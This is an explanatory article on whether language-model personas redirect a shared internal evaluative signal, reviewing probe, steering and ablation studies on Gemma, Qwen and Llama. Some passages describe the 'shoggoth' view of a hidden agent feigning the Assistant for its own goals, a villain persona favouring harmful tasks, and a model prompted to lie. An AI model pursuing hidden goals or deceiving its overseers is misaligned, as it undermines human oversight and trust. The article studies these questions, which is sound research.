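# Do language models have a shared evaluative signal that personas redirect toward different ends?

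## What an evaluative signal is, and three ways personas could use one

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It can play many characters, and a paragraph of instructions in the prompt is enough to switch between them. The switch changes the model's choices as well as its tone and vocabulary. Its choices favour helping people under one prompt and hurting them under another. The network may have a single internal signal for "good" and "bad" that each character attaches to different things, or each character may have its own signal.

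In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, pairs of tasks and let it choose which one to complete. With no instruction about character, the model ranked a comic story set in the world of the TV series *Outlander* near the top and a question about bribing employees to leak information near the bottom. Then they told the model that it was Damien Kross, a man for whom cruelty is an end in itself. Requests to name three types of renewable energy and to explain machine learning in simple words were now at the bottom. The model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, were the same in both cases, and only the text before the task differed.

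A persona is a character of this kind, whether it comes from a prompt or further training. The Assistant is the helpful persona that a chat model plays by default.

### Reading and changing activations

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer of the network adds to this list, and the running total is the residual stream. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains the usual geometric picture, in which the list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and some directions correspond to recognisable properties. How far the point lies along one of these directions measures how strongly that property is present. For example, in the phrase "Michael Jordan plays", the layers build up a "plays basketball" component before the model produces the word "basketball".

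An activation's reading along a direction is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with the direction supplying the weights. If an activation is (3, 1) and a direction is (2, −1), the reading is 2×3 + (−1)×1 = 5. A linear probe is a weighted sum with weights fitted to predict something. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, recorded activations from LLaMA-2-70b-chat as it processed simple true and false statements, and fitted weights that distinguished the true ones from the false ones. A probe that still works on new statements shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it.

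A probe may also pick up on something that merely accompanied the property in its training examples, as Mahadik and Skapars (2026) point out in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* If every false statement in those examples were about chemistry, a "truth" probe might actually be detecting chemistry. It would then fail on a new dataset even though the model represents truth well.

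Researchers usually evaluate a probe for a property that comes in degrees with Pearson correlation, written *r*. It is +1 when two sets of numbers increase together in an exact straight-line relation, −1 when one decreases in an exact straight line as the other increases, and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. Gilg and colleagues used the model's choices to calculate a score for each task, called its utility, and compared the Assistant's utilities with those of Damien Kross, a villain persona. The correlation was about −0.15, which suggests that the villain's preferences are mostly different from the Assistant's rather than the reverse of them.

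Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's behavior by steering or ablation. Steering means adding the direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) did this at a middle layer, using a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default character. A model told to act as a lawyer will normally still describe itself as a language model, but steering it slightly away from the default made it more likely to take on the role fully. Ablation removes a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it. If ablating a truth direction reduces a model's accuracy on true-false questions to chance, the answers depended on that direction. If the model still answers correctly, either it wasn't using the direction or it could fall back on a second copy of the information.

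### Good is a different property from cold

Gilg and colleagues distinguish descriptive representations, which encode what a thing is like, from evaluative ones, which encode how favourable it is to the model in its current context. That an ice cream is cold is descriptive, and that it is good is evaluative. Throughout, "evaluative signal" refers to the evaluative kind in a functional sense that implies nothing about experience. Some theories of consciousness treat such representations as necessary but not sufficient for experiences that feel good or bad, and the experiments of Gilg and colleagues don't test for experience.

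Telling the two apart is harder than the ice cream example suggests. The Assistant avoids harmful tasks, so a probe that predicts its choices could be detecting that a task is bad or just that it is about fraud, and the two look much the same in the Assistant's data. Keeping the task fixed and changing the context can separate them. A phishing email is about fraud whoever writes it, so if its score rises when the model plays a villain, the probe is measuring something other than the email's content.

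A signal that tracks a villain's preferences might only describe the villain. "Damien Kross enjoys sabotage" is a fact about a character, and a reader of a novel can know it without wanting any sabotage. A signal is evaluative when choices follow from it. Gilg and colleagues therefore require that a candidate direction predicts preferences across tasks and contexts, that its value for a task changes when the model's preference for that task changes, and that steering along it changes what the model picks.

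### One network, many characters

*Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), gives an influential explanation of why a network would have personas. A network that learns to predict text has to predict the people in the text, who have all sorts of goals. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, which have no goals but govern animals that do. The network likewise does not "want" what its characters want, and it would simulate an agent with the opposite goals just as readily. From this janus derives the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, and with any degree of competence up to the limit of its own power.

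That essay was mostly about networks fresh from learning to predict text. Chat models also go through post-training, in which developers reward the responses they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, extends the idea to cover this stage. It likens the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. On this account, the network acquires a probability distribution over personas from its first round of training. Each post-training example, an input with the desired output, then serves as evidence. Hypotheses about the Assistant that predict the output gain weight, and the others lose it. A model fine-tuned (trained a little further) to use archaic bird names can start answering other questions as if it were the 19th century, and say that the United States has 38 states. This odd result fits the account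 well, because someone who uses those names is more likely to live in that century.

A reader fairly objected in the comments on the post that, for most of its evidence, the opposite result could have been explained just as plausibly, and that surprising predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence. A co-author defended the evidence, and the reader conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The persona selection model also leaves the present question open. It describes a network choosing among characters, but doesn't specify whether those characters share a mechanism for telling good from bad.

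The rival view is that a single agent underlies all the personas. People in the field call it the shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in horror fiction. On this view, the network has goals of its own, possibly quite alien ones, and plays the Assistant for as long as doing so serves them. Marks and colleagues put the "operating system" view at the other extreme, where the network is a neutral engine and all the goals belong to the personas. In their intermediate view, a simple "router" mechanism picks which persona to run, and its choices may serve a goal that no persona has.

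One experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard these views are to separate. They wrote a user's message that promised one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the result. When heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water, the model put 88% on heads and 1% on tails. Before post-training, the network usually gave about even odds. So the Assistant's preferences show up even when the model is writing as the user. Someone who holds the shoggoth view can read these as the network's own preferences, while on the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues say they are uncertain which view is right.

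Gilg and colleagues looked for something fixed beneath Gemma's personas. They applied a probe trained on one persona to another, then statistically removed the part of its output that the two personas' own utilities explained. If the Assistant underlay every persona, the remainder should resemble the Assistant's preferences more than any other persona's. Instead, it resembled a mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and those of two other personas about as much as the Assistant's. This is evidence against an underlying agent with the Assistant's preferences. The test would not have detected an agent whose preferences resembled none of the seven personas'.

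A shared evaluative signal would be a common scale, which is not enough to amount to a shoggoth. A shoggoth would require common preferences, meaning a ranking of tasks that stays the same whichever character is speaking.

### Three accounts

Write *x*(*t*, *p*) for the activation when the model considers task *t* under persona *p*, and *w* for the readout, the direction along which the rest of the network reads off value. The score is then

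score(*t*, *p*) = *w* · *x*(*t*, *p*)

A fitted probe usually also adds a constant, but this shifts every task's score equally, so it can't change which of two tasks scores higher. A persona could act on this calculation in three places.

- **Redirection.** The persona changes *x*. The readout *w* stays, and the model still picks the task with the higher score, but harmful tasks now sit at the favourable end.
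- **Replacement.** Each persona has its own readout, *w*ₚ. The villain's choices follow a different direction from the Assistant's.
- **Reversed readout.** The scores stay where they were, and so does *w*. Later layers pick the option with the *lower* score.

Suppose the choice is between writing a phishing email and explaining renewable energy. The numbers here are invented. For the Assistant the email scores −2 and the explanation +2, so it explains renewable energy. The villain writes the email on every account:

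| Account | Email, on the Assistant's readout | Explanation, on the Assistant's readout | What settles the villain's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirection | +2 | −2 | Higher score on the Assistant's readout |
| Replacement | −2 | +2 | Higher score on his own readout (email +2, explanation −2) |
| Reversed readout | −2 | +2 | Lower score on the Assistant's readout |

In the replacement row the Assistant's old scores are still lying around with nothing reading them. They might equally have faded to noise.

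Even without measurements, there is some reason to expect personas to share an evaluative signal. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a network of fixed size can represent more if its personas reuse the same circuits and keep only a few directions for what distinguishes them. This argument weakens as networks grow. Gilg and colleagues leave open the possibility that a smaller model fits its personas' preferences into one shared space while a larger one keeps them separate.

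### What each account predicts

Probe transfer means training a probe on the Assistant's preferences, applying it to the villain's activations, and correlating its readings with the villain's own utilities. The direction the probe finds is called the preference vector. If the villain's tastes were exactly opposite to the Assistant's, as in the toy example, redirection would give *r* = +1, a reversed readout would give −1, and replacement would give −1 if the old scores remain or roughly 0 if they have faded.

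The utilities of Damien Kross, a villain persona, correlate with the Assistant's at −0.15. A probe that still tracked the Assistant's preferences while the model played Kross would therefore score about −0.15 against his utilities. Gilg and colleagues use this comparison as their baseline for every persona. A score above the baseline means that the probe has picked up something about the villain's own preferences, as redirection predicts.

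The same figure is evidence against the simplest form of the reversed readout. If the villain differed from the Assistant only by a flipped sign at the end, his ranking would be the Assistant's upside down, and the two sets of utilities would correlate close to −1, which they don't. A narrower version is still possible, in which later layers flip the score only for some tasks, such as harmful ones.

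Training a second probe on the villain and comparing its weights with the first probe's is a less reliable test than it looks, because two probes can make the same predictions with very different weights. In principle, the weights should point the same way under redirection, in opposite ways under a reversed readout, and in unrelated ways under replacement. But if two entries of the activation always hold the same number, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second will give the same output on every task, even though their weights are at right angles. Gilg and colleagues give a similar warning about their own probes, whose weights barely align from one persona to the next, and they put more trust in the probes' predictions.

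Steering separates the accounts better. Take the toy villain and add 5 units of the Assistant's direction to the words of one task:

- Under redirection, steering the explanation lifts it from −2 to +3, above the email's +2. The villain explains renewable energy. Positive steering attracts him to whichever task receives it.
- Under replacement, if his readout is at right angles to the Assistant's, his scores don't move and he writes the email as before.
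- Under a reversed readout, steering the email lifts it from −2 to +3. It is now the higher of the two, so he drops it. Positive steering repels him.

This design also addresses a concern about all such experiments, that the direction tracks obedience to the persona prompt rather than value. Gilg and colleagues argue that if it did, positive steering should push the villain towards the harmful task whichever task the steering is applied to.

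Steering every word of an open conversation is a less precise test, because it raises the evaluation of everything at once. Still, if personas redirect a shared signal, positive steering should make a villain more villainous, since it strengthens whatever he already favours. If the direction instead represented fixed content such as kindness, the same steering should make him nicer.

### The layer matters

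Which of these accounts fits best can depend on which layers of the network one examines. Campbell and colleagues found a clear example involving truth rather than value. They prompted one model either to answer true-false questions honestly or to lie, and tested probes trained under one prompt on activations from the other. Up to about layer 23, some probes were still as much as 90% accurate under the other prompt. After that layer, the accuracy of many fell to as low as 10%, far below the 50% expected by chance, and the honest and lying directions pointed opposite ways. The model seems to compute the truth first and then negate it.

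The researchers then copied activations in layers 19 to 23 from honest runs into lying ones, which raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. They also tried copying only some of the attention heads, the components that move information between words. Copying 46 heads in those layers, under 1% of all the model's heads, raised accuracy to 83% on a set of scientific facts.

In this model's early layers, the signal is the same under both prompts even though the answers are opposite, which would look like a reversed readout. In the late layers, the honest direction scores false statements as true, in line with what the liar is about to say, which would look much more like redirection. This is one model, and lying on instruction is simpler than having a villain's tastes, but the result means that a claim about whether personas share an evaluator is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.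 A steering result also needs to specify the layer, because a push applied after the flip acts on a signal whose sign has already changed.

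## Finding a preference direction in the default Assistant

Training a probe to predict a language model's preferences requires numerical scores, which Gilg and colleagues derived from Gemma-3-27B's choices between pairs of tasks. They drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections, which contain real user requests, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that set one value against another. According to an earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the prompt tells the model to begin its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:" and then complete the task it chose.

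Gilg and colleagues gave the model no persona prompt, which might itself be an unusual condition. To check, they measured the utilities of 200 of the tasks again after telling the model that it was a helpful assistant. The two sets of utilities correlated at 0.975, so the model with no prompt seems to be the ordinary Assistant.

### From choices to utilities

The method for turning choices into utilities comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They treat the utility of an option as a quantity that varies a little each time the model considers it, following a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is then

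P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98. If every task has the same amount of noise, we can set the scale so that the denominator equals 1. This gives the simpler form in the earlier write-up, P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B).

In an example with invented percentages, the model is offered pairs of tasks and picks a comic story over an explanation of renewable energy 69% of the time. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69, the story's utility is 0.5 higher. The model picks the explanation over a question about bribery 93% of the time, so that gap is 1.5. If the bribery question's utility is set at 0, the explanation's is 1.5 and the story's is 2.0. (The zero point is arbitrary because only the gaps affect the probabilities.) These utilities imply that the model will pick the story over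 the bribery question 98% of the time, though it has not yet been offered that pair.

If it then picks the story over the bribery question only 90% of the time, no three scores fit all the results exactly. Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that make the full set of choices most probable. Here, that would narrow the gap between the story and the bribery question to somewhere between 1.3 and 2.0.

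Six thousand tasks form almost 18 million pairs, too many to run. An algorithm from Mazeika and colleagues therefore selects the most informative pairs, those whose tasks have close current scores and few comparisons so far. In the earlier write-up, about 15 comparisons per task were enough for 10,000 tasks. Utilities from three repeat runs correlated with the first set at 0.94.

This method requires coherent choices, because no utilities fit a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and found that these cycles became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest. They only asked the models which outcome they preferred, whereas Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), had 20 models carry out the task they chose, as Gilg and colleagues did.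 They also found that coherence increased with capability. Some of the preferences have no obvious source in training. For instance, the models tended to choose the shorter version of a job more often when it was tedious, such as sorting a list alphabetically, than when it was creative. Several models also had a strong bias towards either the first or the second option, which is why Gilg and colleagues randomised the order.

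Even a well-fitted utility may not predict much beyond choices of the same kind. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the utilities of seven models and their behaviour, even though those utilities predicted an average of 94% of the choices held out from fitting. Here, "utility" means a summary of forced choices, and does not imply that the model will work harder for a task with high utility.

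### From utilities to a direction

Once they had the utilities, Gilg and colleagues gave the model each task on its own, as an ordinary request, and recorded the residual stream activation *x* at the token that marks the end of the user's message. By then the model has processed the whole request but hasn't written any of its answer. The probe predicts the task's utility as *w* · *x* + *b*, where *w* is the preference vector and *b* is a constant.

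Gemma's residual stream has 5,376 numbers at each token, and there were only 4,000 tasks for fitting the weights. With more weights than examples, an ordinary fit could reproduce every utility perfectly and learn nothing general. Ridge regression avoids this by penalising large weights. It minimises

Σ (μᵢ − *w* · *x*ᵢ − *b*)² + α‖*w*‖²

where the sum runs over the training tasks and ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A larger α forces the probe to rely on patterns that many tasks share. Gilg and colleagues used another 1,000 tasks to choose α and the last 1,000 to test the probe, against utilities from a separate run of choices.

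On these new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.867 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger open-weight model from Alibaba. In a harder test, a probe trained on tasks from 13 of the 14 topics, such as maths, coding and fiction, predicted utilities in the remaining topic. The correlation dropped only to 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen. The earlier write-up also reported a correlation of 0.915 for a third model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

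Most of the technical choices made little difference. On Gemma, the probe worked best at layer 32 of 62, but changing α several-fold in either direction or reading a neighbouring token changed the correlation by less than 0.01. The choice of tasks mattered more. Gilg and colleagues removed each of the five collections in turn, refitted everything, and measured the cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines ranged from 0.96 down to 0.71, and the lowest came from leaving out the collection of simple instructions. So the method finds roughly the same direction each time, but the exact direction depends on the tasks used.

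The probe is applied to one task at a time, in a prompt that offers no choice, and its score still helps predict whether the model will later choose that task over another. A reader of the earlier write-up suggested that the probe might be detecting which text is likely to appear in the answer, rather than a preference. This objection would be serious if the probe were applied to a prompt containing both tasks, but it is less serious when the prompt contains only one.

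### Is the probe just reading the text?

The Assistant likes maths and fiction and avoids harmful requests, so a probe could predict many of its choices just by recognising topics.

Probes for other properties have had this problem. *The Illusion of Intent* examined probes for malicious intent using AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random malicious example above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When the study removed the most telltale words, AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10, because the probes had been recognising vocabulary. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found smaller drops, of 8 to 38 points out of 100, after removing text that gave away the behaviour a probe was meant to detect.

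To find out how much the text alone could explain, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that turns a passage into a list of numbers summarising its content. The probes on Gemma's and Qwen's own activations predicted the utilities better, and by a wider margin on topics left out of training.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* first used an encoder with 22 million parameters, which scored 0.35 on unseen topics against 0.82 for Gemma's activations. A reader objected that this comparison was unfair and suggested the Qwen encoder, which did much better and came close to a probe on the version of Gemma from before post-training. Much of the original gap came from the weakness of the small encoder.

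It is puzzling that the version before post-training does well at all (*r* = 0.63), since a network that only continues text hardly has preferences about tasks. The write-up offers two explanations. The network may already represent what the current character would value, whoever that is. Or it may have complex descriptive features that happen to correlate with value, and learn during post-training to use them in making choices.

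The baseline shows that a good general summary of the text isn't enough to match the probe, but Gemma could still simply have a richer summary than the encoder does. The same reader proposed testing this by training probes on one model's activations to predict another model's choices. If each model's activations predicted its own choices best, a richer summary could not be the whole explanation. The write-up notes that this test is difficult because models have similar preferences. Wang and colleagues found that the rankings of two models typically correlated at about 0.79 across ten types of question.

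The encoder may also contain some evaluative information of its own, both because ordinary text is full of approval and disapproval and because Gilg and colleagues trained its probe on the Assistant's utilities. At the end of the user's message, the encoder separated harmful requests from harmless ones better than the preference vector did. For the default Assistant, then, a task's content and how much the model favours it are often too closely tied to separate.

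### Changing the preference but not the task

Gilg and colleagues separated the two by keeping the tasks the same and giving the model instructions such as "you adore cheese" and "you hate cheese". For each task, they measured how much the instruction changed the task's probe score and how often the model chose it. On tasks about the subject of the instruction, these changes correlated at about 0.95 in both Gemma and Qwen.

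*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes the set-up, which used eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather, with one positive and one negative instruction for each. Across all the tasks, related to the subject or not, the correlation was lower, at 0.65. The write-up then measured a new set of utilities under these instructions. They hardly correlated with the usual ones (*r* = 0.11), but the probe, with its original weights, still predicted them (*r* = 0.63).

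Matching keywords can't explain this. "You adore cheese" and "you hate cheese" both share the word "cheese" with a cheese task, but "you hate cheese" lowers the score. In a harder version, the instruction was about cheese and the task was a maths problem that mentioned cheese, so the model's liking for maths could work against its new dislike of cheese. The correlation was still 0.86. When the instruction included opposing preferences, such as loving cheese and finding maths tedious, the correlation was 0.88.

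In the most delicate test, the model read two versions of a ten-sentence biography that differed in only one sentence, which mentioned an interest in one version and an aversion to the same thing in the other. The probe scored 50 tasks under both versions. The task matching the interest showed the largest difference in score in 36 of 40 comparisons and the second largest in the other four, each time behind a similar task.

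A probe that only identified the task's topic would fail all of these tests, but one that only tracked what a cheese lover would choose could pass them. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed. The tests also don't show that the model's choice depends on the signal.

### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in one prompt, added the preference vector at every word of one task, and subtracted it at every word of the other. When they scaled the vector to 6% of the average activation norm at that layer, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, Gemma chose the same task about 1% of the time. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The preference vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, so it could overcome one of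 the Assistant's strongest preferences.

Gilg and colleagues picked the layer in a trial on 50 pairs and then measured the effect on 150 pairs, two of which had been in the trial and 38 of which contained a task from it. They also decided which strengths to report after seeing the results. These are real flaws in the test, but they could hardly produce a swing from 1% to 99% by themselves.

Pushing only one of the tasks had a weaker and uneven effect. When both tasks were harmless, a strong enough negative push made the model avoid the pushed task every time, while a positive push made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, since the Assistant already rates most ordinary tasks highly.

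The steering effect peaked at layer 23, was concentrated in layers 17 to 26, and disappeared above layer 35. The probe predicted utilities best at layer 32. Each layer has its own fitted vector, so the vector that steers best is not quite the same as the one that best predicts utilities.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* had found a much smaller effect. Steering on 300 pairs of tasks where the model was undecided moved the probability of choosing a given task by only about 17 percentage points. The direction came from layer 31, well past the peak that the later experiments found, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Some of the "undecided" pairs were also ones where the model always chose whichever task came first. Steering with the same direction at the start of the model's reply moved its ratings of single tasks from mostly "bad" to somewhere between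 "neutral" and "good", but steering on the words of the task had no noticeable effect.

In the experiments of Gilg and colleagues, steering along the preference vector also affects whether Gemma refuses requests.

Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but steering along its direction produced nothing like Gemma's swing with any of the methods that Gilg and colleagues tested. They suggest that Qwen's mixture-of-experts architecture might be responsible. It sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so steering at a single layer may not carry through in the same way. The signal could also be a by-product that later layers don't use, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) suggests may be true of readable directions in general. So far, only Gemma's direction meets the three conditions that Gilg and colleagues set for an evaluative signal (prediction, change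 with context, and control of choice).

Similar gaps exist for properties other than preference. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B and broke the model's activations down into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, then by how much they affected the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of answers, while removing the same number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds that encoding a concept and generating text rely on separate circuits in two model families. If preferences work like this in Qwen, a probe could be very accurate even if steering with it has very little effect.

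### A direction the model can do without

Steering shows that a large push along the preference vector is enough to change Gemma's choice, but not whether Gemma normally needs that direction to choose. The usual test for this is ablation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes Elazar and colleagues' use of ablation on directions found by probes.

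When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector at every token, Gemma made the same choice as before on 98 to 99% of pairs, including when they removed it at layer 23, where steering works best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving between 75% and 96% the same.

Adding a direction can strongly steer a model's choices even when removing it has little effect, because the model may store the same information elsewhere. Suppose the model stores each task's value twice, in two entries of the activation, and chooses the task with the higher total. A task worth 2 has a total of 4, and a task worth −1 has a total of −2. Adding 10 to the first entry of the worse task raises its total to 8, so the model chooses it. But deleting the first entry for both tasks leaves 2 against −1, so the model still chooses the better one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found a similar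 pattern for the language a model writes in. Adding a direction reliably switched the language, but removing it did not completely erase the information about which language to use.

Gilg and colleagues favour the explanation that the choice depends on many directions, no one of which is essential. Removing a random direction might do more harm because it overlaps slightly with several that the model is using. They also mention that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activation to matter. But a random direction is just as small a part, and removing one changed up to a quarter of the choices. Random directions may instead overlap with a few unusually large components of the activations, which the fitted probe mostly avoids. The damage would then be general, and the control would provide little evidence about preferences. Removing a group of preference-related directions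 at once would be a better test.

Gilg and colleagues also tested directly whether other directions carry the same information. They removed the preference vector from Gemma's recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that probe's direction, and repeated the process. Each new probe predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well as the first, but performance on topics left out of training collapsed once the first direction was removed. They conclude that the later probes rely on topic-specific features, and that the first direction is the main one that works across topics.

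This makes the ablation result harder to interpret. If the model had a full second copy of the general signal, as in the toy case, the second probe should have detected it and worked on new topics too. The remaining signals work only for the kinds of task the probes were trained on. Perhaps Gemma can choose well enough using several of these narrower signals together, or using information that no linear probe detects. Or the general signal may play a small part in ordinary choices and a large one only when an experimenter amplifies it. This last possibility would weaken the case for calling the direction Gemma's evaluator, but the existing experiments don't distinguish it from the others.

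Gilg and colleagues claim only that there is a direction that predicts and steers preferences, and they explicitly do not claim that it is unique. "The preference vector" therefore refers to one direction found by a particular method. One can still reasonably ask whether other personas use it too, but even a clear yes would not establish that they use nothing else.

In a final experiment, Gilg and colleagues tested where the model stores its choice after making it. They ran the same two tasks in both orders, copied the activations at the end-of-message token from one run, and pasted them into the other. Pasting at all layers changed the model's choice in 57% of cases. Pasting at one layer at a time had almost no effect up to layer 24, changed the choice in more than half of cases from layer 28 to layer 34, and had almost no effect again at layer 35. By layer 35, the model seems to have finished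 reading the choice from that token, even though a probe can still detect preferences there.

In a follow-up on 200 prompts, the basic transplant changed 84% of choices. Renaming the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered this only to 75%, while replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered it to 31%. So the token carries partly a position, something like "the second one", and partly information that depends on which tasks are on offer. This suggests that in Gemma, steering acts on the words of the tasks in layers 17 to 26, and the result then collects at the end of the message, where later layers use it. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If this account is right, steering alters a signal that comes before the decision, and an activation from the end of a two-task prompt would reflect a choice already made as well as a judgment of each task.

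## Directions that track reward and task success

Gemma's preference vector scores a task before the model begins it. A model could also keep a running estimate of how well it is doing during a task, and researchers have found directions that behave like such an estimate in several models. Some then trained the model to pursue a new goal and measured the direction again. This tests for redirection by showing whether an existing signal comes to track the new goal.

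### Value functions and prediction errors

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to earn more of them. Its value function gives the total reward it can expect from its present state *s* onwards:

V(*s*) = E[ *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … ]

Here *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are future rewards, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Value depends on the goal. A chess position with a high value for White has a low value for Black, although both players are estimating the same thing, their own chance of winning.

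A prediction error is the amount by which things turn out better or worse than the last estimate. If the system moves from state *s* to state *s′* and collects reward *r* on the way, the error is

δ = *r* + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*)

Suppose a language model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, with γ set to 1. At the start it has a 40% chance of success, so V is 0.4. It finds a useful substitution and V rises to 0.9, an error of +0.5. Then it drops a minus sign and V falls to 0.2, an error of −0.7. Its final answer is wrong and the reward is 0, so the last error is −0.2. The three errors add up to −0.4, which is the final reward minus the first estimate.

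Temporal difference (TD) learning corrects the estimate before each error, V(*s*), by adding a fraction of the error, δ, to it. With a fraction of one tenth, the first error above would raise the opening estimate from 0.4 to 0.45.

The best-known biological example of a prediction error comes from dopamine cells in monkeys. As The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes it, the cells at first ignored a light and fired more when juice came. After training, they fired when the light went on, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. This is how a prediction error should behave, because a trained monkey can't predict the light but expects juice once it is on.

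### The value axis in Qwen3-8B

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something like a value function in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They used a guessing game in which a player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. After a success or five failed attempts, the player gets a new paragraph with the same criterion. The player works out the rule somewhere between the second and the sixth paragraph, and from then on gets every paragraph right on the first try.

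Qwen only read these games. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote all 300 of them in imitation of Qwen's style, which let the researchers choose the moment of discovery. They then took the first paragraph after the discovery and split it at the word or mark that satisfied the criterion. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the split comes at the dash. Before it, the player has yet to do what earns the reward, and after it, success is assured. The value axis is the difference between the average activations on the two sides:

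*v* = average over games of ( mean of *h*ₜ after the split − mean of *h*ₜ before it )

where *h*ₜ is the activation at token *t*. If the average before the split were (1, 4) and the average after it (3, 3), the axis would be (2, −1). Unlike a probe, this method fits no weights.

The axis separated the tokens before the split from those after it with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 criteria that were not used to build it. A direction that only tracked position would also do well on this test, because the tokens after the split come later in the paragraph. The researchers warn that their method may have picked up features specific to the game.

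Their results on maths and code are better evidence. Qwen worked on 455 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and then answered the question "Do you think your answer is correct?" Its activations lay further along the axis when it answered "yes" than when it answered "no". The pattern reversed when the question asked whether the answer was *in*correct, so the axis doesn't just track agreement. Even before Qwen replied, their position along the axis predicted which problems it would usually say yes to, with an AUROC above 0.75.

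Readings on the axis were also lower for solutions in which Qwen backtracked, with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider", than for solutions in which it didn't, and they dropped sharply around the backtracking itself. This comparison used stretches of text at the same distance from the start, so position can't explain it. On 225 programming problems, the reading was usually higher for a correct solution than for the same solution with its lines shuffled or its variable names reduced to single letters. The gap was smaller when correct solutions were compared with versions containing subtle bugs.

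Steering changed the model's behaviour as expected. Adding the axis made Qwen more likely to judge that a half-finished solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack. Qwen also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Subtracting the axis produced more backtracking and long, rambling comments.

### Teaching a model to favour arbitrary words

Jiang and colleagues then gave the signal a new target by training 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from lists of four or five unrelated items. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable and the other less. The training does not refer to the value axis.

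After training, the copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The researchers then inserted each item from a list into the model's reply and measured its position on the axis. The chosen word ranked highest in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36.2% after. The figure rose for 44 of the 50 words. In ten further copies that had learned to *avoid* a word, that word ranked lowest in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

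The change carried over to text unrelated to picking from lists. In ordinary sentences containing each word, the favoured word's reading rose about 25 times as much as the readings of the other 49 words. When the researchers told a copy to use its favoured word in a program's variable names, it wrote fewer comments and type hints, as it had under positive steering. An avoided word had the opposite effect.

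Of the three accounts, this looks like redirection. The axis came from the original Qwen, so the readout *w* was fixed, and training moved an arbitrary word towards the axis's favourable end. The word was harmless and had no prior link to success.

The effect is partial, though. A copy that picks "accordion" 88% of the time, when the word ranks first on the axis only 36% of the time, must be choosing largely by some other means. A follow-up on ten of the copies supports this. When the favoured word was in the user's list and not yet in the reply, training barely changed how often it ranked first (19.3% before, 20.2% after). And in the original Qwen, steering along the axis on a word in the user's list didn't make the model choose that word more often.

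Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis tracks how confident the model is in what it is doing, not how desirable an option is. A model that has learned to say "accordion" should be confident of success once it has said the word. So the value axis fails one of Gilg and colleagues' conditions for an evaluative signal, that steering along it should change what the model picks.

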